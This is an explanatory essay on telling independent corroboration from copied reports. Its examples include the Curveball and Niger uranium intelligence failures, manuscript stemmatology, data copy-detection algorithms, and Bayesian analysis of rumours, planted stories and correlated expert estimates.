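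Even a full record of who spoke to whom might not show how strongly the reports support the rumour. Pilditch and colleagues usually represent dependence with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how some events affect the probability of others. They argue that these work well for a few sources but fail for even a small social network, in which the sources also talk to one another. One difficulty is that the arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, but people who discuss a rumour influence each other. A listener who knows about every conversation can partly avoid this problem for a single rumour by dating each one, since Tuesday's conversation can't have influenced Monday's.

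### The informant known as Curveball

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons. They expressed high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons and said, citing several sources, that it had mobile facilities for making them. In February 2003, six weeks before the invasion, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council about four people who knew of these facilities. He said that one was a chemical engineer who had been present during production, and that two of the others had confirmed that the facilities existed.

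A presidential commission's report, published on GovInfo, later showed that nearly all of this intelligence came from the engineer, an Iraqi codenamed Curveball. He spoke to a foreign intelligence service, which passed its notes to the human intelligence branch of the American Defense Intelligence Agency. Between January 2000 and September 2001, that branch sent out almost 100 reports from him. According to the National Security Archive, a Senate investigation also found that Powell's claim was based mainly on Curveball.

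The other three people had supplied one report each, and none of the reports held up:

- An asylum seeker said in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities, then contradicted this in October 2003.
- A defector connected with the Iraqi National Congress, an exile opposition group, said that Iraq had decided to build mobile laboratories in 1996. American officials issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator.
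- A fourth source described equipment on trucks and railway cars. The CIA later discovered that he was not the direct source of the report credited to him.

The agency that had issued the notice did not withdraw the defector's original report or attach the notice to it, and within months analysts were using his claims again. For the October estimate they cited a *Vanity Fair* article that had quoted him as an unnamed defector. A drawing of the sources might have shown them that this was the same story officials had already rejected.

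The commission did not find that these three people were repeating Curveball. It also reported that the CIA had found no evidence that the exile group had coached Curveball. Tracing reduces about 100 reports to a single origin, but it doesn't discredit the other three sources, which investigators checked individually and found unreliable.

Much of the remaining support did not show that the weapons existed. Satellite images confirmed the locations of some of the buildings Curveball described. A CIA officer objected in December 2002 that this showed only that he had been to the places, not that he knew of any weapons work there. She also suspected that some of his knowledge came from published material. American contractors had established that the design he described would work, but this was not evidence that anyone had built it.

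Opinions from allied services added less support than they seemed to. A CIA memorandum recorded that several services had met in 2001 and all judged the core of Curveball's reporting to be reliable, but they were all assessing the same man's story. The number and detail of his reports were also weak support. Their consistency made it less likely that he was answering at random, but did not rule out a prepared story.

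There were warnings before the war. Images of one site showed a wall across the path the mobile units supposedly used. Analysts suggested the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive satellites. A CIA division chief said a representative of the foreign service had told him in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. The chief thought little of it at the time because he assumed there were other streams of reporting and didn't know how much depended on Curveball.

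Investigators established the truth by going to Iraq and checking what Curveball had said about himself. The people he had named as designers of the project didn't know him. His former supervisors said his office had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret work had begun there. He had described an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed he was out of the country at the time. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he couldn't explain how vehicles had got past a solid six-foot wall. The agency withdrew his reporting that May.

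The commission blamed the failure mainly on strong assumptions about Iraq, which had made analysts too ready to accept his story. But it also noted that the agencies had no electronic system to show which finished papers relied on which sources. Once an informant was discredited, officials couldn't easily find everything that depended on him.

### Uranium from Niger

Before the war there were also several reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, and most of these did share an origin. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* records that the CIA first reported an agreement on 15 October 2001. A second report, on 5 February 2002, included what was supposed to be the agreement's exact text, and a third followed in March. The information in all three came from one foreign intelligence service, which news organisations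 widely identified as Italian.

Then other apparent confirmations arrived. France had also concluded that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. In September 2002 the British government said publicly that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The following month, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome a set of papers, some of them about the supposed sale.

The State Department's intelligence analysts soon doubted that the papers were genuine, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, recognised them as forgeries as soon as it saw copies. The papers had faulty letterheads, forged signatures and wrong titles for officials. One dated a meeting to Wednesday, 7 July 2000, but that day was a Friday. The IAEA's head told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the papers were forged,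 and the CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*.

Discrediting the papers did not by itself discredit the earlier reports, which the CIA had received before the papers reached the embassy. But the errors in the papers also appeared in the "verbatim" text that the foreign service had supplied in February 2002, so that report must have drawn on the forgeries too. The CIA withdrew two of its three reports. It reissued the third with a warning, because that report contained some information that was not in the forged papers.

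The United States learned on 4 March 2003 that the French assessment had relied on the same documents, according to the Senate committee's finding quoted by Talking Points Memo, a political news site. Three governments had appeared to agree about a sale, but all of them were relying, directly or indirectly, on one set of forgeries.

Some of the evidence had a separate origin but supported a different claim. In February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger. A former prime minister told him that he knew of no uranium contracts with Iraq, but that in 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he had taken to mean uranium. In remarks to Congress that GovInfo also publishes, a speaker quoted the Senate committee's conclusion that most analysts thought Wilson's report made the original reports more credible. Wilson's account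 gave some support to the idea that Iraq was interested in uranium, but much less to the claim in the forged documents that Niger had agreed to sell it.

The origin of the British claim is still disputed. The Washington Times (2004) quotes an official British review which found that the government had intelligence from "several different sources" that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999 to acquire uranium. But the CIA concluded in June 2003 that, without the forged documents, there was too little other reporting to show that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. The public can't settle this by tracing the reports, because they don't know who the British sources were. "Several different sources" may mean several origins, but the phrase would also have described the Italian and French reports before anyone examined the documents.

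### Working rules and their weak points

People who judge reports every day often rely on a fixed rule instead of tracing each one to its origin. Many newsrooms, for example, don't publish a claim from an unnamed source until a second source has confirmed it. This two-source rule protects them against a single liar or a simple mistake. But in the factory, a reporter could satisfy the rule by talking to the machinist and the storeman, who are both repeating the driver's guess.

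The rule also depends on what counts as confirmation. A manager who says "Yes, I've heard that too" has confirmed only that the rumour exists, which the reporter already knew. The Digital Resource Center's *Evaluating Multiple Sources who Verify Information*, a lesson in judging news, teaches students to give extra weight to multiple sources only if they are independent, and to prefer sources who can show evidence over those who merely assert. It suggests asking whether a source has "opened the freezer", meaning looked for themselves.

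Spivey would go further and stop journalists from treating a second source as sufficient on its own. Where possible, they would need evidence that is hard to fake, such as recordings, or documents whose source they can establish. Establishing the source is essential. The journalist in Rome had documents about a uranium sale, but they were worse than useless until someone found out where they came from. A strict rule of this kind would also exclude many true stories, because they leave no recording or document behind.

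Intelligence officers in NATO countries use a grading system often called the Admiralty code. They give each report a letter for the reliability of its source, from A for completely reliable to E for unreliable, with F for a source they cannot judge. They also give it a number for the credibility of the information, from 1 for confirmed by other sources to 5 for improbable, with 6 for information they cannot judge. The two grades are separate because a reliable person can pass on a false story and a known liar can tell the truth.

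Judging a source's reliability separately from the plausibility of his account could have prevented one misunderstanding about Curveball. The October 2002 estimate described him as "credible", apparently meaning only that his account was technically plausible. The commission pointed out that an ordinary reader would take this to mean that the man himself was reliable.

However, the letter usually describes whoever delivered the report, who may be several steps from its origin. The receptionist at the factory might deserve a B because she is honest and generally right. An officer who treated the storeman, the machinist and the news site as confirmation would grade her report B1, nearly the highest mark available, for a guess that a driver made over lunch. An officer who insists on independent confirmation can avoid this, but has to trace the reports first, and the grade doesn't show whether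 anyone has traced them.

Under the principle of multiple attestation, which is especially common in research on the New Testament, historians consider a saying or event more likely to be authentic if it appears in several sources that did not depend on one another. Historians who apply this properly count origins rather than texts. Most scholars think that the gospels of Matthew and Luke both drew on the gospel of Mark, so a story that appears in all three in much the same form may have only one independent source. By this standard, the five reports at the factory would count as two.

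The weakness of the method is that nobody can ask the authors how they knew. The number of witnesses depends on who copied whom, and scholars disagree about that. Many believe Matthew and Luke also shared a second source, now lost, and they treat a saying found both there and in Mark as having two witnesses. Others think Luke used Matthew and the lost source never existed, in which case the same saying may have only one witness.

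Two writers who never saw each other's work can both record a story that people were already repeating before either began to write. Their agreement then shows only that the story is older than both texts, and the story may still have started as a rumour.

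## Detecting copying when the origin is hidden

The gospel writers are long dead, and a colleague at the factory may refuse to say who told her about the closure. Comparing accounts can still reveal a common origin. The most useful evidence is usually a shared mistake, because the truth may explain why two people give the same right answer but not why they give the same wrong one.

### Why a shared mistake counts for more

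Nobody yet knows whether the factory will close, so the listener can't tell whether the rumour itself is mistaken. But people who pass on rumours usually add details, and the listener can check some of these. Suppose two colleagues both mention the month in which the firm last changed hands, which is on public record. As with the month of closure earlier, there are ten possible answers. A colleague who relies on her own memory is right 40% of the time, and her mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine.

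| What the two colleagues say | Pairs in 1,000 if they answer separately | Pairs in 1,000 if one copies the other | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same right month | 160 | 400 | 2.5 |
| The same wrong month | 40 | 600 | 15 |
| Different months | 800 | 0 | 0 |

The colleagues are 15 times more likely to give the same wrong month if one copied the other (0.6 against 0.04), but only 2.5 times more likely to give the same right month (0.4 against 0.16). One shared mistake is therefore about as strong evidence of copying as three shared right answers. If the listener initially put the chance of copying at 10%, a shared right answer raises it to 22% and a shared wrong one to 63%. A second shared mistake, about an unrelated detail, would raise it to 96%.

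Both ratios come from one rule. If a source working alone would give a particular answer with probability p, two separate sources both give it with probability p × p, while a source and its copier both give it with probability p. So for any answer that two sources share,

**likelihood ratio for copying = 1 / p**

The probability p is 0.4 for the right month and 0.6/9 for any one wrong month, which gives the ratios of 2.5 and 15. If colleagues were right 90% of the time, the ratios would be 1.1 and 90. So when two well-informed people agree on something true, their agreement is almost no evidence of copying, but a shared mistake is very strong evidence of it.

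The rule also shows that a shared mistake is good evidence of copying only if the mistake is rare. In the earlier example where half of all mistakes fell on March, p was 0.3, so two colleagues who both wrongly say March give a ratio of only 3.3.

An unusual detail shared by two sources doesn't prove copying, because true details can be unusual too. If two colleagues both mention a surveyor in the loading bay, one may have heard about him from the other, or both may have seen him. Finding out whether the surveyor existed would help, because if he didn't, they can't both have seen him.

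A shared mistake probably has a common origin, but it does not show which colleague copied the other or whether both heard it from a third person, and the closure may still be real.

### Manuscripts with the same errors

Textual critics, who reconstruct lost works from later handwritten copies, have long relied on this argument. In a chapter of Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020), Paolo Trovato accepts 1872 as a reasonable date for the start of the method. That year, Gaston Paris published an edition of a medieval poem about Saint Alexis and systematically grouped its manuscripts by shared errors. Correct readings don't show how manuscripts are related, since any number of copyists may have transcribed the original faithfully.

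The University of Helsinki's *Error, conjunctive* gives an example from a work by Thomas Aquinas. One manuscript has *omnia* ("all things"), which the sense requires, while two others have *divina* ("divine things"). Two copyists are unlikely to have made this mistake independently, so the two manuscripts are probably related.

To find out whether one is a copy of the other, critics look for a different kind of error. The University of Antwerp's *error (separative)* quotes a rule from the German scholar Paul Maas. If manuscript A contains an error nobody at the time could have corrected by guesswork, and B has the right text, B does not descend from A. If each of the two *divina* manuscripts has an error of this kind that the other lacks, neither is a copy of the other, and both go back to a lost manuscript that already had *divina*.

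The same reasoning works at the factory. Suppose two colleagues both give the wrong name for the landlord. The first also gives the wrong end date for the lease, but the second gives the right one and could not have worked it out. The second must have got at least the date from somewhere other than the first.

According to the University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant*, a shared error is useful evidence of copying only if two copyists are unlikely to make it independently and later copyists are unlikely to correct it. It adds that some scholars treat this as a matter of degree. Two manuscripts of a satire by Seneca have *nimium* ("too much") where he wrote *mimum* ("mime"). Either copyist could have replaced the rare word with the common one, so this error alone wouldn't show that the manuscripts are related. They also share the meaningless *actibus* for *ac talibus* ("and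 such"), which is better evidence because two copyists are less likely to make that error independently.

Once critics know how the manuscripts are related, they stop giving them equal weight. They discard a manuscript copied from another that survives, because it can add no evidence about the original. They count three manuscripts that descend from one lost copy as one witness, so a single manuscript from a separate line may carry as much weight as all three.

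The method can fail when a copyist works from two manuscripts and uses each to correct the other. The resulting copy may contain fewer errors than either and look like the best witness, although it depends on both. A colleague who hears two versions of a rumour and reconciles them into a single account could mislead a listener in the same way.

### Copying between databases

Websites often take data from one another without saying so. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, developed a way to detect this from the data alone. It is harder than the manuscript problem in one respect, because nobody has told the computer which answers are wrong. To find the copiers it needs to know the mistakes, and to find the mistakes it needs to know the copiers. The algorithm therefore estimates both, over and over:

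1. For each pair of sources, count the questions on which they give the same true answer, the same false answer and different answers. Use these counts to calculate the probability that one copied the other. In the first round, allow for each answer being either true or false.
2. Add up the support for each answer, giving less weight to sources that probably copied it.
3. Treat the answer with the most support as true.
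4. Estimate how accurate each source is, and give accurate sources more weight.
5. Repeat with the new estimates until the results settle.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five sources that list where five computer scientists work. Source 1 is right about all five scientists. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3 and made some changes.

| Researcher | Source 1 (all correct) | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
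|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

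A majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. In the first round, the algorithm gives a 99% chance of copying between any two of sources 3, 4 and 5, and an 87% chance between sources 1 and 2, which agree on three researchers. After discounting the likely copies, it is right about everyone except Carey. In the second round, the chance for sources 1 and 2 falls to 18%, because the answers they share now appear to be true, while the other three still share mistakes. Step 4 then gives source 1 more and more weight, and by the fourth round the algorithm is right about Carey too.

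The researchers also tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookshops, covering 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results for 100 books against the covers. Choosing the most common list was right for 71% of these books. This rose to 83% after allowing for copying, 87% after also allowing for the bookshops' accuracy, and 89% after also treating similar lists as partial agreement.

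Among 2,916 pairs of shops with at least ten books in common, the method flagged 508 as probably dependent. The researchers tested whether the lists of authors were right, but not whether those shops had really copied. The calculation also assumed 100 equally likely wrong lists for each book. But most of the mistakes in the majority vote were missing authors, and two shops could easily leave out the same author independently, so some of the 508 pairs may be false alarms.

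*Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with American state capitals. Two poor sources both say that the capital of New Jersey is Atlantic, and this shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 49. They also agree on two other false capitals and one true one, and disagree about a fifth. Together, the five answers put the probability that the sources are independent at 0.00004. When two other sources, each right 99% of the time, agree on four true capitals, the probability that they are independent falls only from 0.80 to 0.79.

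Li and colleagues speed up the search by examining the most suspicious shared answers first. For the two poor sources, two shared mistakes were enough to establish copying. A listener with little time could likewise start with the strangest detail that two reports share.

How much harm copying does depends on how accurate the copied source is. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) compared websites that gave share prices and flight times. Some named the site their data came from, or passed users' searches on to it. When the researchers kept only one site from each such group, the accuracy of the most common answer rose from 86.4% to 92.7% for flights, but only from 90.8% to 92.3% for shares. The flight sites had copied more bad data, while the largest group of share sites took its figures from a company that was right 92% of the time.

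That company's data also shows a limit of the shared-mistake test. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the test becomes ineffective when the copied source is a good one, because there are few mistakes to share. The listener may then fail to notice that ten accurate reports all come from one source. This does little harm while that source is right, but all ten reports will be wrong when it makes a mistake.

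Some sources copy only part of what they report. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) suggests comparing a source's accuracy on the claims it shares with another source to its accuracy on its other claims. If a colleague is nearly always right about her own department but often wrong about things the driver also says, she probably gets those things from him.

### When the copies are in the majority

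If five colleagues repeat one wrong date and a sixth gives the right one, the listener may take the majority's date as true. The five then seem to agree on a correct date, which is weak evidence of copying, and the sixth seems to be mistaken. To avoid this, Dong and colleagues made their algorithm allow for copying starting in the first round, before it had settled on any answers.

This doesn't always work. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, tested two versions of the 2009 method on 13 question-answering systems built on five language models. Six of the systems used the same weak model and tended to make the same mistakes. On a set of exam questions, the two versions were right 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 62% for a majority vote, although these differences were not statistically significant.

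Berti-Equille then added artificial systems that all gave the same wrong answer to each question. Weighting by shared mistakes gave the right answer only about 46% of the time, because the wrong answer now appeared to be true. When the added systems shared a known model, counting each model's systems as roughly one vote gave the right answer about 86% of the time. When the common model was hidden, discounting any systems that often agreed, rightly or wrongly, still gave the right answer about 72% of the time.

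But discounting all agreement also penalises sources that agree because they are right. In other tests, discounting usually helped when the largest group was weaker than the rest and hurt when it was the strongest. Berti-Equille found no way to tell the two cases apart without some known answers. Twenty known answers were enough to identify a single system that did better than any method of combining the systems on three of the four sets of questions. The listener should check a few details against a lease, a public register or another outside record, rather than rely on the majority of colleagues to identify mistakes.

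### Wording, timing and corrections

Identical wording is the easiest sign of copying to notice, because people who see the same event rarely describe it in the same long sentence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles for matching five-word sequences and found that 18.9% were close copies of an article from another outlet. In a sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 carried the same news agency story and 40 came from newspapers with the same owner. Other pairs came from outlets that had licensed the same article or reproduced the same press release.

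In 27 of the pairs, however, the stories were different and only standard text matched, such as a login page or a paywall notice. Spoken rumours also contain standard phrases, so two colleagues who both say that the factory is "closing its doors" may both just know the expression.

Different wording does not prove independence either. The same search found 92% of articles that the researchers lightly edited, but none of those that a language model reworded. Metales and colleagues therefore tried a second test, which measures how many of the names, dates, numbers and quotations in a later article are missing from the earlier one. Separate reporting usually adds new details, such as another witness. This test caught between 81% and 91% of the reworded articles, depending on which model rewrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

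But it caught only 17% of the pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source in the ordinary way. A journalist who rewrites an agency story often adds a few names and figures, which can make the article look like separate reporting even if its central claim comes from the agency.

A shared omission can also point to a common origin. If two colleagues describe the landlord's letter at length and neither mentions that it offers a new lease, both may have heard about it from someone who left that out. The omission is weaker evidence if the offer was in small print on the last page, where two readers could each have missed it.

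Dates can show that one report did not come from another, but both may still have come from an earlier one. A burst of reports within an hour suggests that they prompted one another, but it could also follow a public event, such as the posting of a notice. People may also report something long after they learned it.

Another test is whether other sources change their reports after one source does. Suppose the driver says March and then changes it to May. If the storeman and the receptionist also switch to May the next morning, they are probably following him. The evidence is much weaker if the firm announced the new date that evening, because independent sources would change their reports too. A shared change to another wrong date is therefore stronger evidence of copying than a shared change to the right one.

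A report that stays the same may still be a copy. The receptionist may have heard the driver's first version and missed the correction. One of the share-price sites in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* stopped updating in June 2011, so it could not have copied any later corrections.

### Why honest witnesses differ

People who see the same event notice different things and forget different parts of it. Suppose two colleagues both saw the surveyor, and each remembers any small detail correctly 80% of the time. Both will be right about 64% of the details, and they will occasionally make the same mistake. The chance that they agree on ten out of ten details is only about 1%. If they do, the listener has reason to wonder whether they rehearsed the story or got it from the same person.

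Small differences are no reason to reject two accounts. One colleague may remember a white van and the other a grey one, and both may still be right that a surveyor came. A difference matters more if neither colleague could easily have got it wrong, for example if one says the surveyor stayed all day and the other says he never got past the gate.

Differences between accounts don't prove independence, because retelling also produces differences and someone can add them on purpose. When Metales and colleagues told a language model to add invented names, numbers and quotations to its rewritten articles, their second test caught 74% of the articles, down from 91%.

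Dong and colleagues tested deliberate deception by adding false sources to 25 others. The false sources all gave the same wrong answer to one question. If they copied all their other answers from one false source, even 1,000 of them could not get the wrong answer accepted. If they copied only half of those answers and filled in the rest at random, six were enough. Four were enough if the source they copied was right about everything else and they copied 80% of its other answers.

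False sources of this last kind found it much harder to lie about several things at once. It took more than 700 of them to get five wrong answers accepted, because every extra falsehood was another shared mistake. Asking about more than one point therefore helps, but it protects less against fabricators who vary more of their answers. When the sources copied only half, 100 or fewer were enough to get fifty wrong answers accepted.

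The listener can also check details that appear in only one account. If one colleague says the surveyor signed the visitors' book and the other says he parked across the fire exit, the book and the security camera may show whether either is right. Someone who made up the story could easily invent such details, but could not control what the book and the camera recorded.

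## Discounting reports that are partly dependent

Even after asking questions and comparing accounts, the listener may not know whether the second colleague had her own source or only repeated what the first colleague said. One report justifies a 31% belief in the closure and two independent reports would justify 64%, so the right figure is somewhere in between.

Suppose that before the second colleague speaks, the listener thinks there is an even chance that she repeats whatever the first one says. If so, she is certain to agree, as Goldman's blind follower does. If not, she reports a closure with the usual probabilities of 0.6 and 0.15. Once the first colleague has reported the closure, the chance that the second will too is:

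If the factory is closing: (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8

If it is not: (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.15) = 0.575

Her report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.575, or about 1.4, and raises the probability of closure from 31% to 38%.

Her agreement is evidence that she is copying. A colleague with her own source would back up the first only 29% of the time, while a repeater always would, so her agreement raises the chance that she is a repeater from 50% to 78%. Weighting the 31% for a repeater and the 64% for a colleague with her own source by these new probabilities gives 38% again (0.78 × 31% + 0.22 × 64%). Weighting them equally would give about 47%, which is too high because it ignores the evidence of copying.

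The halfway figure is correct if the listener estimates a 50% chance of copying after taking the two colleagues' agreement into account, but not if the listener made that estimate before learning that they agreed.

The discount is steepest when copying seems unlikely:

| Chance, before she speaks, that the second colleague only repeats the first | Likelihood ratio of her report | Probability of closure after both reports |
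|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 64% |
| 10% | 2.7 | 55% |
| 25% | 1.9 | 46% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 38% |
| 75% | 1.1 | 34% |
| 100% | 1 | 31% |

A 10% chance that the second colleague copied the first removes more than a quarter of what the second report would have added. Two colleagues with separate sources seldom both report a closure that isn't coming, so copying, though unlikely, accounts for over 40% of the cases in which the second colleague backs up a false report.

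The table assumes that a repeater passes on everything she hears. If she would repeat only 40% of it, a 50% chance that she is copying gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8 and a probability of 45%, because her agreement is then weaker evidence of copying.

### Two people with the same evidence

Two colleagues may also rely on the same document but read it separately. Pilditch et al. calculate the effect for the two friends who predict a thunderstorm. They assume that the forecast is right 80% of the time, that each friend passes it on correctly 80% of the time, and that the prior probability of a storm is 50%.

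A friend can rightly predict a storm in two ways. The forecast may be right and the friend may pass it on correctly, or the forecast may be wrong and the friend may get it the wrong way round. The chance that one friend predicts a storm is therefore:

If a storm is coming: (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68

If it is not: (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.32

One friend's prediction raises the probability of a storm from 50% to 68%. If a second friend makes the same prediction after hearing a separate forecast, the probability rises to 0.68²/(0.68² + 0.32²), or 82%.

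If both heard the same forecast, it is either right for both of them or wrong for both, and only their own mistakes are separate. The chance that both predict a storm is then:

If a storm is coming: (0.8 × 0.8²) + (0.2 × 0.2²) = 0.52

If it is not: (0.2 × 0.8²) + (0.8 × 0.2²) = 0.16

The probability of a storm is 0.52/0.68, or 76%. The second friend still adds eight percentage points because the first might have misheard. After one friend's prediction, there is an 80% chance that the forecast was for a storm, and after two the chance is 94%. If the friends never made mistakes in passing on the forecast, we would know what it was from the first friend, and the second would add nothing.

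The difference grows with more friends. If three friends heard separate forecasts, their reports bring the probability to 91%, and enough such reports could bring it arbitrarily close to 100%. The probability is only 79% if all three heard the same forecast, and more friends who heard it can't bring the probability above 80%, because the forecast is right 80% of the time.

The same limit applies to factory colleagues who have all read the landlord's letter, since none of them knows whether he meant it.

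### When everyone may be repeating a planted story

Sometimes one hidden cause could explain everything the listener hears. Suppose the firm is about to negotiate over pay, and a manager may have spread talk of a closure to frighten the staff. The listener puts the chance of this at 5%, whether or not the factory is really closing. If the story was planted, everyone the listener asks will repeat it. If it was not, colleagues answer separately, with the usual probabilities. When the listener asks n people and all of them report the closure, their reports together have a likelihood ratio of

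**(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6ⁿ) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15ⁿ)**

| People asked, all of whom report the closure | Likelihood ratio if a plant were impossible | Likelihood ratio with a 5% chance of a plant | Probability of closure | Probability that the story was planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 26% | 21% |
| 2 | 16 | 5.5 | 38% | 48% |
| 3 | 64 | 4.8 | 35% | 68% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 2.5 | 22% | 87% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 1.1 | 11% | 99% |

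A closure is most probable when two colleagues report it. A third matching report lowers the probability, and ten bring it almost back to the initial 10%. Colleagues who answer separately often haven't heard about a closure even when it is real, so all ten would report a real one only about 0.6% of the time, whereas they would all be certain to report a planted story.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this effect with a Roman pot found in Britain. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time, so archaeologists repeat it. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the substance the test detects, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Five positive results in a row make British origin about 95% likely. Each further positive result makes it more likely that the pot is contaminated, and the probability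 of British origin falls back towards 50%.

They apply the same reasoning to identity parades, in which a witness tries to pick out a criminal from a row of people. Based on experimental results, they assume that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. A badly run parade could lead 90% of witnesses to pick the suspect, guilty or not. If one parade in 10,000 is this badly run, the case against the suspect is strongest with five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. If one parade in 100 is this badly run, and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% likely.

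This can happen without anyone lying or conferring. The suspect may stand out from the others in the lineup, or happen to look like the criminal. In the factory, an honest misunderstanding at a staff meeting could do as much harm as a deliberately planted rumour.

Gunn and colleagues see an early recognition of the problem in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, which had 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, had to acquit a defendant if all of them found him guilty. In the identity parade model, guilt is barely more likely than not when that many witnesses agree. But the reason in the Talmud passage that Gunn and colleagues quote is that judges must postpone a sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. That reason concerns whether anyone has argued the other side, and it does not show that the lawmakers suspected a common error.

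The listener's 5% was only a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. If the chance that the rumour was planted is 1%, the probability of closure given unanimous reports peaks at 65%, when three people agree. If the chance is one in a thousand, it peaks at 91%, with four people. Anyone who claims to be 99% sure of a rumour because many colleagues agree is also claiming that a common cause is extremely unlikely.

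The model also assumes that someone is equally likely to plant the story whether it is true or false. If they were twice as likely to plant it when a closure was really coming, even ten people's reports repeating it would together have a likelihood ratio of about 2.

Reports can be more convincing when not everyone asked has heard the rumour. Suppose the listener asks five people, and four report the closure but the fifth has heard nothing. If a planted story would have reached everyone, the fifth person's answer rules out a plant, and the probability of closure is 93%, compared with 22% when all five report it. If a planted story would have reached each person only 90% of the time, the two figures are 61% and 28%. These figures assume that the listener chose whom to ask. If people come forward only when they have heard the rumour, their agreement is much weaker evidence, because the listener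 doesn't know how many others had heard nothing.

It also helps to ask someone the plant could not have reached. After five colleagues have agreed, one report from a clerk in the town's planning office, with a likelihood ratio of 4, would raise the probability of closure from 22% to 52%. Five more colleagues agreeing instead would lower it from 22% to 11%.

### How many independent estimates a group is worth

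Rumours often contain numbers, such as how many weeks the factory has left. A listener can average several people's estimates, but has to judge how much more accurate the average is than one person's guess. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

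The answer depends on the correlation between their errors, written ρ. It is 0 if one person's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if everyone is always wrong by the same amount in the same direction. Suppose that n people are equally accurate, that each one's error has a variance (the average squared error) of σ², and that every pair has the same correlation. The variance of their average is then

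**σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n**

With m independent people it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people that the group is worth:

**m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it:

| Correlation between errors | 2 people | 5 people | 10 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 5 |
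| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Suppose each colleague's estimate of the closing date is typically ten weeks out. The average of five independent estimates would typically be about four and a half weeks out. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of five would typically be more than eight weeks out, and even the average of a thousand would be nearly eight weeks out. Averaging reduces the errors that are peculiar to each person but not those they share, such as a belief that the firm's largest order runs until June. If the correlation is above 0.5, the average of two independent estimates is typically more accurate than the average of any number of correlated ones.

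Experts' judgments often seem to be highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell in a year. The average correlation between two forecasters was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

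Putting 0.60 into the formula would make the thirteen forecasters count as about 1.6 independent ones, but this could be too low. The 0.60 measures how closely their forecasts moved together, whereas the formula uses the correlation between their errors. Thirteen excellent forecasters would agree closely because they were all nearly right. This is the difference between plain and conditional independence. To measure the correlation between errors, the listener would have to compare past estimates with what happened.

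Broomell and Budescu's model suggests that correlation between the clues people use has an especially large effect. In its simplest case, if two people each rely on a different clue and make no random errors, their judgements are exactly as correlated as the clues. One colleague may watch overtime and another may watch building repairs. If overtime and repairs both fall whenever the firm is short of cash, the colleagues' estimates will move together even though they watch different things.

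They also describe a formula by Hogarth which shows that the best person to add to a group is not always the most accurate one. Suppose the first colleague's estimates have a correlation of 0.6 with the true values. Adding a second colleague who is just as accurate, but whose estimates have a correlation of 0.6 with the first one's, raises the correlation between their average estimate and the truth to 0.67. Adding a less accurate colleague instead, whose estimates have correlations of 0.4 with the truth and only 0.1 with the first one's, raises it to the same level.

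The effective number is meant for estimates of a quantity and can mislead when used for yes-or-no reports. It always rises as the group grows, even if only slightly, but in the case with a possible plant, five unanimous colleagues were weaker evidence than one.

### When dependence does not weaken support

Philosophers of science have long thought that varied evidence supports a claim more strongly than similar evidence, if everything else is equal (the variety-of-evidence thesis). Bovens and Hartmann started a debate about how often the thesis fails by describing an exception, in which consistent readings from one instrument show that it is not producing random noise.

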